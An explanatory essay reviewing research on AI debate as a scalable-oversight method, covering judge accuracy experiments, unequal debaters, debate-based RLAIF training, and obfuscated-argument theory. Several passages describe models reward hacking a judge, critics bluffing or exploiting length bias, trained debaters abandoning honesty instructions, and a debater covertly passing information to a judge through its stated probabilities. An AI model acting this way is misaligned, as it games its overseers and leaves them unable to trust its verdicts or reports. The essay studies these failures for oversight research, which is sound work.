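In the 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues, practised human debaters had read a story that the judge had not. Debate helped judges more than consultancy did. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. That change made both debaters weaker.

Khan and colleagues got better results in 2024 by making AI debaters more persuasive. In their most successful method, a model wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument, and a second model that had not read the story picked the draft most likely to convince a judge. With 16 drafts, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. The corresponding figures for AI judges were 76% and 54%. Greater persuasiveness improved judges' accuracy in debates but reduced it in consultancies.

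A consultancy resembles a debate against an opponent who says nothing, so the result for consultants is a clue to what happens when only one side improves. The comparison is imperfect because a weak reply may mislead a judge more than silence would.

These judges depended on the debaters for facts about the story. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate general-knowledge questions in front of a weaker model, Claude 2, with nothing hidden, the debates did not help. The 2024 study of weaker judges tested debate more widely, on nine sets of questions that included mathematics, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, though this is fairly easy when half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see.

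When models in that study chose their own side, a lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so its success was almost no evidence that its answer was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1). An opponent's replies kept the judge from accepting many of the wrong choices, but the judge also accepted right choices slightly less often.

### A tournament between unequal models

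Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament that shows how often stronger debaters beat weaker ones. They made 20 debaters out of four models by varying how many drafts or critiques each could use, then held 40 matches of 291 questions each. Because they usually paired debaters with similar records, the winner took 60% of the debates or fewer in 29 matches and more than 75% in only four.

Some matches isolate the effect of preparation because the same model argued both sides. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts beat GPT-3.5-Turbo with one draft 77% of the time, which implies a lead of about 1.5 in log-odds if t is 1. Claude 2.1 with four drafts beat the same model with one draft 60% of the time. Writing several drafts and trying them on a stand-in for the judge is much like rehearsal, and it gave the model no new knowledge. Part of the benefit was specific to the judge. GPT-4-Turbo both picked the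 drafts and judged the debates, and when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts, the 77% win rate fell to 64%.

In the most uneven match, Claude 2.1 revised its arguments after criticism and beat GPT-3.5-Turbo, which wrote only one draft, 86.5% of the time. This figure appears to average debates in which Claude was right and debates in which it was wrong. If so, Claude must have won at least 73% of the debates in which it was wrong, even if it won every debate in which it was right. A win was therefore at most 1.37 times as likely when Claude was right as when it was wrong, and should raise a judge's belief that Claude is right from 50% to no more than 58%. If t is 1, the lead is about 2.2, so a win should raise her belief to 56% and a loss should lower it to 14%.

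The published table does not include the judge's accuracy in these uneven matches. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy separately, in debates between copies of one model. One could predict the missing figures from their ratings for arguing right and wrong answers, but only on the doubtful assumption that being right helps a model equally against every opponent.

### When one critic is enough

More recent models have made it possible to test debate on harder problems with nothing hidden. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, uses 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A model writes a solution and argues for it. The same model, in the role of critic, then says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison, a consultant defends its own solution without a critic, so no model has to argue for an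 answer it would not have given.

The study scores judges on how well they recognise both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything does badly. Adding a critic improved scores by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and did not improve them in the other two. One of the gains shrank to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three pairings that improved, the judges mainly got better at recognising incorrect solutions.

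In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said, for example by working through an input on which the critic claimed a program would fail. In a sample of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, these judges had done some checking of their own in at least 91% of full debates. In the unsuccessful pairings, adding a critic made judges check less often. The rate fell from 82% to 31% in one pairing and from 67% to 53% in the other, as judges began to summarise the critic's objections rather than test them.

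We can't tell from only five pairings which condition matters more, because both held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. In principle, a critic who is no better than the judge could still help by noticing different mistakes, as a second proofreader does, but the two unsuccessful pairings showed no sign of this.

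Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who also read the rebuttals. Khan and colleagues likewise found that their AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and that weaker judges did worse when debates went on longer. If this holds more generally, debates could leave out the rebuttals with little loss of accuracy. A rehearsed debater would then lose the advantage of prepared replies but keep the advantage of a prepared opening.

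### People and AI models as judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half the judges started with a true general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had existed, and about half with a false one.

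In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The rise in accuracy after debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was unimpressive. The percentages imply 92 judges, and 92 people tossing coins would be at least as accurate about 9% of the time. The debate judges finished only 9 points above the consultancy judges, a gap that could be due to chance with groups this small. Human judges did far better in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where debaters could use verified quotations.

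The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows their accuracy when the experimenters did not tell the model to hold any particular belief, with human judges' accuracy for comparison.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
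| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of the larger models probably had little to learn because they already knew the facts, while Gemma, a very small model, may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. In some debates, the experimenters also told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief. Its accuracy was 13% before those debates and 8% after them, although it may just have been following instructions.

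### How far ahead can the debaters be?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind the model it oversees. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, and rated how well the model played each side of four games. In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and tries to pick the correct answer.

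On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. We would expect the finding about debaters if both sides improved together, so it doesn't mean that a judge would be safe if only one debater improved. On another set of questions, neither the judges' ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance that oversight succeeds when the overseer is 400 points behind in general ability. They allowed for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every stage has to succeed. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, compared with 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for preventing a simulated AI escape. These figures fall for stronger systems. The comparison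 favours debate, since a judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing. The 400-point gap here is between overseer and debaters, so it is not comparable to the 400-point lead that lets one debater beat another ten times in eleven.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a judge who believes whatever a model tells her. If the model is usually honest, she will usually be right without providing any oversight. In a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

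One proposed measure compares how strongly a judge believes a model when it argues for the truth and when it argues for a falsehood. If the judge gives the model's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is truthful and 0.6 when it is not, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The ratio of the two probabilities, 1.33, is much like a likelihood ratio for being persuaded. A judge who believes everything gets a score of 0. In a small test with 100 mathematics problems and one weak judge, debate scored higher than consultancy, and the score rose as the debaters became more persuasive.

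### Several judges

A jury might correct the mistakes of a single judge. When Carro and colleagues combined people's judgments by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident jurors, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after reading the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. The voting results reuse judgments from the other experiments, so they don't independently confirm that debate works.

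AI juries of seven were no more accurate than juries of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they didn't have to agree, a juror who alone held the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while one who alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. On juries of different models, lone jurors abandoned right answers 19% of the time and corrected wrong ones 26% of the time, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed juries from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experimenters also gave the jurors on mixed juries different personalities, so the improvement may not be due to the variety of models.

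The debaters were equal in all of these experiments. When they are unequal, a jury can be less accurate than a single judge. Suppose three jurors decide independently and t is 1. If the debaters are equal, the majority will be right 82% of the time, compared with 73% for one judge. If one debater leads by 3, the majority will be right only 52% of the time, compared with 55% for one judge. The favourite is likely to persuade each juror even when she is wrong, and a majority vote overrules the occasional juror who votes against her. However, her rare defeats are stronger evidence against her when a jury decides. They lower a listener's belief that she is right from 50% to 2%, compared with 13% when a single judge decides.

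### Why copies of one model can be unequal

Using the same AI model on both sides removes g, but one side may still have the easier task. Such an advantage acts like the term b in the earlier model, so having the two copies swap sides will not remove it.

Most models have learned to be honest, so a debater assigned a wrong answer may concede. Khan and colleagues found that this happened often, and they used the most plausible wrong answers to make it less common. Concessions make debate look more accurate than it is. Suppose the debater with the wrong answer concedes in 20% of debates, and judges are right in 60% of the others. Overall accuracy will be 68%, but the extra 8 points depend on the debater's honesty. They could disappear with a deceptive model, or with one that had learned in training to argue only to win.

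The copies may also share a belief that favors one side. In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told the debaters' beliefs, it usually rated the ones that went against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinions could explain both results. If the debaters tended to favour the same positions as the judge, they would win more often when defending their beliefs, even with worse arguments. Whether or not this explanation is correct, a false belief shared by the debaters and the judge is a problem for oversight. If the shared belief adds 1 to the wrong side's log-odds of winning, and being right adds 1 to the other side's, the judge is equally likely to pick either side.

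The order of speeches can favour one copy as well. The second speaker had a large advantage in most of the 2025 debates by Carro and colleagues, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between taking turns and arguing simultaneously. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when they swapped which answer appeared as A and which as B, while remaining more than 98% confident. They therefore judged every debate with the answers in both positions. When debaters take turns, swapping the speaking order requires running the whole debate again, because the second speaker's replies depend on what the first has said.

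Finally, a model's training data may favour one side, for example by containing a thousand versions of a popular argument and only a few good replies. Both copies of the model would have been trained on that argument, but only the copy assigned to the side it supports could use it. The effect would resemble a rehearsal asymmetry, even though neither copy had practised for the debate. None of these experiments measured this effect. A future experiment could do so by comparing well-known disputes with newly invented ones that have the same structure, since the training data would contain no stock arguments about the new ones.

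### A weak honest debater against a strong dishonest one

The most worrying mismatch for oversight is a strong debater defending a false answer against a weak debater defending the true one. The main AI experiments reveal little about this case, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Did the judge vary? | Did both debaters get stronger together? | Did unequal debaters meet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, to compute ratings |
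| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | Yes | Yes | Yes, to compute ratings |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | No | No | Yes, but without known answers |
| Engels and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Yes | Yes, across pairings | No |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No | No |

The two experiments that rated unequal debaters on questions with known answers used the ratings mainly to test whether stronger pairs of debaters make judges more accurate. Very few studies seem to report directly how often a weak debater with the right answer loses to a strong one with the wrong answer.

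A suitable experiment would use debaters of, say, four strengths, rated on a separate set of questions. Debaters of each strength would defend the right answer against debaters of every strength defending the wrong one, which gives 16 combinations. All 16 would use the same questions and judges. Some judges would answer without a debate, to show what they already knew. The wrong answers would have to be plausible, and the researchers would report how often a debater conceded.

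The results would make it possible to estimate g and t separately. Let P be how often the stronger debater wins when it is right, and Q how often it wins when it is wrong. In the model used here,

g = ½[ln(P/(1 − P)) + ln(Q/(1 − Q))]

t = ½[ln(P/(1 − P)) − ln(Q/(1 − Q))].

For example, if P is 95% and Q is 85%, then g is about 2.3, t is about 0.6, and a win by the stronger debater has a likelihood ratio of only 1.12. Comparing t across the 16 combinations would show whether the truth advantage shrinks as the debaters become less equal. This would take many debates, because even with 300 questions on each side, which is enough to make a difference between 95% and 85% clear, a difference between 92% and 88% could easily be chance.

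The stronger debater's advantage should sometimes come from a better model and sometimes from more preparation by the same model, such as extra drafts or a practice debate against the opponent's case. These two advantages might produce the same g but different values of t, because a better model may invent a better false argument, while more preparation may only help the debater present the same argument more convincingly.

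The researchers could also tell half the judges how large the gap between the debaters is, to see whether judges then reach more accurate verdicts or only become more sceptical of the stronger debater. New Jersey's jury instruction made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses but not more accurate.

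## Keeping debaters balanced during training

Telling a judge about a gap between two debaters does not prevent the gap. In the AI experiments described so far, researchers mostly used existing models unchanged or picked the best of several drafts. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and a model trained by debating can become much better at one part of a debate than at another.

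### When the verdict becomes the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, gets a score called a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In debate training, the reward comes from the judge's verdict, so each side practices against the same judge thousands of times. Irving and colleagues point out that no debate is needed after training, because the model can answer the question directly. The main aim is to train a model that gives better answers, and accurate verdicts serve that aim.

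The danger is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced a clear case with no opponent present. A small model solved school mathematics problems and judged its own solutions without seeing the right answers, and Zhou trained it to write solutions that it would approve. The share it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. (Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason and got 84% right, the gap was only about 9 points.)

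In one of Zhou's runs, the judge approved about 96% of correct solutions both before and after training, but its approval rate for wrong solutions rose from 65% to 91%. The likelihood ratio of an approval therefore fell from 1.5 to 1.07, so after training an approval was almost no evidence that a solution was correct.

An opponent who points out mistakes might prevent this. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate short stories that the judge could not read. Training raised its win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67% and the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a lone consultant did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much from the stories. The versions that did best with their usual judge also did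 best with a different one.

Answering the opponent seems to have added little to the judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time when they read speeches for both answers by models that had never seen each other's arguments. Balance was also easy to keep in this experiment, because both debaters had the same job, spoke at the same time and had the same number of turns.

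### Why one model in both roles can still be unequal

Irving and colleagues suggested keeping debaters matched through self-play, in which one model argues both sides. They also expected self-play to set the difficulty automatically, since a beginner only has to beat another beginner, and as one side improves, the other has to improve too. Self-play had already produced very strong programs for chess and Go.

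In more recent experiments, however, the two sides have different jobs. One copy of the model solves a problem and the other criticises the solution. The copies share all their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but the model can still learn one job faster than the other. The critic may also benefit from speaking last, or from a judge who finds objections more convincing than solutions.

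Training can widen a small difference between the debaters. If the judge believes a certain kind of objection slightly too readily, the critic learns to make it more often, and the solver may have no turn to reply. Irving and colleagues also worried about cycles in which both sides learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that has started lying again.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

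Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed test so far, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The trained model began slightly below that level but soon passed it.

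The solver wrote a solution, the critic responded, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards added to 1, apart from penalties for breaking the rules on format and length. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver for being correct.

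On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without one and training on true answers. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also had only three runs without a critic, four with one and one with true answers.

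After accuracy peaked, it fell in training without a critic even as the reward kept rising, but stayed close to its best level in training with one. This difference matters more than the height of the peak, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and risks training past that point.

The judge's reliability followed the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. A judge who approves everything gets no credit on this measure, unlike on the share of correct verdicts. The coefficient fell steadily when the solver had no opponent and stayed stable for much longer when the solver had one.

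Instructions to be honest lost their effect during training. In most runs, the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because a concession gave the point to the solver. Critics told instead to make the strongest case against every solution ended up behaving the same way. The fact that an early critic objected was therefore some evidence of an error, but with a late critic the judge had to assess the objection itself.

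The effect also worked in the other direction. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. This is a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to change than one following a prompt.

Skill at convincing a judge also carries over to new problems. The difference in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller when the reward came from an AI judge than when it came from true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A model that has learned those weaknesses can exploit them on any subject, unlike Rowbotham, whose prepared answer about ships only helped him on that one. The carry-over can also be useful. When Reedi and colleagues evolved written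 instructions for debaters, selecting for persuasiveness gave a smaller drop between training and test questions than selecting for the judge's accuracy, and test accuracy was at least as good.

### When the critic wins almost everything

These results depended on a limit on how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without the limit, its replies grew much longer and it soon won on almost all problems, because the judge was treating length as a sign of quality. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge in some way unless the rules restrain them.

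A critic that always wins harms the solver's training as well as the verdicts. Suppose, using the earlier model, that being right is worth 1 in log-odds and that the critic leads by 5. The solver gets 1.8% of the votes when it is right and 0.2% when it is wrong. If the votes are independent, about 86% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones will get none of the eight votes. An occasional vote for the solver is still good evidence that it is right, but most comparisons between a good attempt and a bad one show no difference, so the solver has little to learn from.

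The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on the critic's reply, with a penalty that grew the further the reply ran over. The solver's first solution had no word limit. Solver accuracy and training progress were similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The only other setting they report is no limit, so we don't know how far above 150 words the limit could go before the debaters became unbalanced.

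The limit works as a handicap because it restricts only the side that was winning too easily, whereas short turns in public debates restrict both speakers. For a different imbalance, the advantage of speaking first or second, Irving and colleagues suggested borrowing komi, the extra points that one player receives in Go. Komi would be awkward here because adding a fixed bonus to the solver's reward would raise the reward for good and bad solutions equally, so it would not change what the solver learned. The bonus would have to affect the verdict, for instance by making the judge require stronger evidence before rejecting a solution. Even then, the critic could try to meet the higher standard by writing more, which a word limit prevents.

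But the limit also restricts honest critics. A critic can point out a wrong sign in a few words but may need several hundred to explain a subtle error in a long proof. In the model, the limit reduces the critic's lead, but it may also reduce the truth advantage on the problems where the judge most needs help. Kenton and colleagues accept this drawback and want less restrictive ways to balance the game.

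Human judges may need similar protection. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for jargon. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. Longer arguments had the largest estimated effect, about 11 points, but no single style's effect was statistically significant. They kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary long-winded arguments may have less effect.

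### A rebuttal for the weakest judge

Giving the solver a rebuttal can also restrain the critic. It made no difference with the standard judge, probably because that judge was already handling the critic well enough. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Without a rebuttal, the critic learned to bluff, and the weakened judge often accepted its claims. Adding a rebuttal kept this judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy almost up to the level it had reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

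This is encouraging, since people overseeing much more capable systems will be weak judges too. But a rebuttal both lets the solver expose a false objection and gives the solver the last word, which the critic had before. The solver's rebuttals grew more emphatic and accusatory during training, so some of the benefit may have come from balancing the pressure the two sides put on the judge. Having both sides make a final statement at the same time would help separate the two explanations.

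### Why other experiments came out differently

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with another 2026 experiment, in which a different team also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to win with unfounded criticism and the judge's verdicts got worse. A solver can improve under a deteriorating judge because it can still learn which of its attempts are better if the judge approves, say, 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones.

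Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. The other team's model had nearly mastered its problem set before training began, so Kenton and colleagues think the team had to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason. Easy problems could affect the critic in particular, because if 95% of solutions are correct, it spends 95% of its practice attacking correct work, where it can win only by misleading the judge. If 70% are correct, it has real errors to find in 30% of its debates. The two experiments also used different models, judges and rules, so nobody can yet say how much of the difference is due to the problems.

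The research group Arcadia Alignment ran its 2026 experiments without any training. For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. To roughly imitate training, they calculated what would happen if a solver or critic chose the best of ten attempts. On programming, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic corrected this, but choosing better critiques made no clear difference. Rebuttals improved results on programming and puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs.

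This suggests that a fixed critic may be enough. But in preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that training against a fixed critic did no better than training without one. Both findings could be correct, because a long training run gives a solver much more opportunity to discover what a fixed critic overlooks than picking the best of ten solutions does. Arcadia Alignment also used critics that could not reason before writing, and its sample was too small to detect a modest benefit from better critiques.

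A critic may be limited by its ability to persuade rather than by its knowledge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the true answers. The critics learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the correct verdict. A critic that classifies solutions better than the judge, as the successful critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did, is of little use if it can't persuade the judge.

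Sometimes neither side learns much. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained one model to break claims into smaller ones and another to estimate the probability that each was true. The rules should in theory favour honesty, but the estimates did not become reliably better and the first model hardly changed. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives that work for ideal players and what training can find. However, small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and a noisy reward could be enough to explain the failure.

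### What to monitor

The simplest warning sign is a lopsided win rate between roles. Irving and colleagues noted that the first sign of a model learning to manipulate its judge might be that it always wins when it speaks first. Similarly, the critic won nearly every time when there were no word limits.

When one side solves and the other criticises, however, the solver in a balanced debate should win as often as its solutions are correct, rather than half the time. If 75% of its solutions are correct, a 50% win rate would mean that at least a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. Even a 75% win rate wouldn't guarantee good verdicts, as the table shows for this solver and three imaginary judges.

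| Judge | Approves correct solutions | Approves wrong solutions | Solver's win rate | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Likelihood ratio of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 30% | 75% | 3.0 | 0.14 |
| Approves at random | 75% | 75% | 75% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dominated by the critic | 4% | 1% | 3% | 4.0 | 0.97 |

Win rates reveal the third judge's problem but not the second's. To detect the second judge's problem, developers need some questions with known answers and a separate record of how often the judge approves correct and wrong solutions. Zhou recommends keeping these answers out of training and hidden from the judge. The sample also has to be fairly large. With 400 problems and 100 wrong solutions, a measured approval rate of 30% for wrong solutions is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

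Steady win rates can also hide change, because two sides that improve together may keep the same score. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested solvers against slightly earlier and later critics, and critics against slightly earlier and later solvers. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the solver for the first 40%. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared.

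Adding judges can be a weak check. In Zhou's experiment, a panel of three judges from different model families still approved 55% of the wrong solutions after training, even though approval had to be unanimous. A judge required to commit to its own answer before assessing the solution did much better, approving only 1% of wrong solutions, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer but didn't have to commit first. But that judge could solve most of the problems itself, and debate is meant for problems that the judge can't solve.

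Open-ended research may have no answer key. Developers could instead use old questions whose answers have since become clear, or insert errors into finished work and see whether the judge approves it. But the model may already know the old answers, and inserted errors may be easier to find than the ones a trained solver makes.

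## When a false argument costs more to refute than to make

A critic may know that a solution is wrong and still lose because finding the mistake would take more computing power than it has. Theorists have therefore looked for rules that let the debater defending the truth win with less computation.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues analyzed debates in which both debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge can do only quick computations. They proved that such a debate can settle any question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need billions of years. Complexity theorists call this class of questions PSPACE.

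One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points out a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

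Bob can do this only if he can count the primes in each half himself, which is easy below a million but infeasible for numbers hundreds of digits long. If he knew the total was wrong but not which half contained the error, he would have to guess in every round, and he would guess right 20 times in a row in only about one in a million debates.

### One false step among a thousand

Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. She shakes a coin in a sealed box and splits her claim into two steps:

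1. Either the coin shows heads or the bridge is safe.
2. Either the coin shows tails or the bridge is safe.

If both steps are true, the bridge must be safe, since the coin can't show both sides. Because the bridge is unsafe, exactly one step is false, but neither debater knows which. Alice can split each step again in the same way, using more coins. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 steps, and only one is false.

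Anyone could defeat this argument by opening the boxes. In a real debate, Alice would replace the coins with facts about the bridge that would take a lot of work to establish. If the judge had time to check only ten steps at random, the false argument would pass about 99% of the time and a sound one would always pass. Passing would therefore be almost no evidence that the bridge is safe, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.01.

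The coin example is an everyday version of one in formal logic that Barnes and Christiano gave in *Debate update* (2020). They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Bob has time to speak but doesn't know which step to attack, whereas the victim of a Gish gallop may know what is wrong with every claim but lacks the time to say so.

### How the problem arose between people

Barnes and Christiano found this problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They chose judges who had passed a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. At first the dishonest debaters won by dodging questions or by changing what their words meant halfway through. New rules dealt with much of this. For example, debaters had to list their claims and then argue about one of them. A teammate who had not seen the later exchanges could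 also be asked what an earlier statement meant.

The remaining problem was long arguments with a flaw that nobody could locate. The researchers built such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. They chose a relevant claim that would probably be true if the dishonest answer were right, and had about an even chance of being true if that answer were wrong. The dishonest debater argued for that claim, then supported it with another chosen in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater either was defending something true or had accumulated enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

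An expert can know that an opponent's answer is wrong and still not find the flaw in the argument, because the expert may have reached the right answer by a shortcut learned from solving many similar problems. The shortcut doesn't reveal which of the opponent's steps is false, and it is hard to justify to a judge who hasn't solved those problems.

The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest physics arguments, one of which had about 30 steps with less than half of it expanded. A dishonest critic can say that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Even a judge who is 99% sure of each of 60 independent steps should be only 55% sure that all of them are true.

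Barnes and Christiano gave examples rather than counts of debates won and lost. They had not run a controlled experiment or systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples do show that the problem can arise in ordinary subjects as well as in mathematics. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or if it would stay correct unless many steps were false.

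### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 scheme by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, removes the need to guess. Alice must write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument is false, at least one of the written steps is false, and Bob can find it. No amount of computing power would let him find a false step in a sound argument.

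Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge could decide a debate about a computation of roughly a million simple steps by reading only 23 bits (yes-or-no values). Twenty locate the step that Bob disputes. The other three are the result Alice claimed for that step and the two earlier values it depends on. The calculation assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

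Human judgments are less clear-cut, so the 2023 scheme also has a version that allows for disagreement among human raters. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study, claiming a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

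The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous, depending on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in people's judgments. Even if a one-point change in the judgments moves the probability of the conclusion by at most one point, the published rules require about 20 million ratings to settle one objection, because the average has to be accurate to within 1 in 600. A better proof could probably reduce this. If the conclusion is twice as sensitive, the number quadruples. The scheme also guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning each debate, so a win for Alice has a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5, and the judge needs to repeat the debate to be confident.

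An honest debater can be much weaker than its opponent under these rules, as long as it can handle the whole argument. If one step in a million is false, a critic who can read only a tenth of the steps will miss it nine times out of ten. An honest Alice will lose if her argument is too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that this can happen even when the AI's computation is short, because the version a person could check may be far longer. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to explain in advance why every part of the code works.

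The proof also requires the human judgments to be right on average at every step, and the debaters to predict them accurately. Even a correct verdict doesn't control everything else the judge learns. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater can send the judge information about an unrelated matter by slightly shifting her stated probabilities, without much risk of losing. This information adds up over many rounds.

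### Putting probabilities on the steps

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) returned to splitting claims as the debate proceeds, but Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. At the end, the judge's answer settles whether Bob's last probability was wrong in the direction Alice said.

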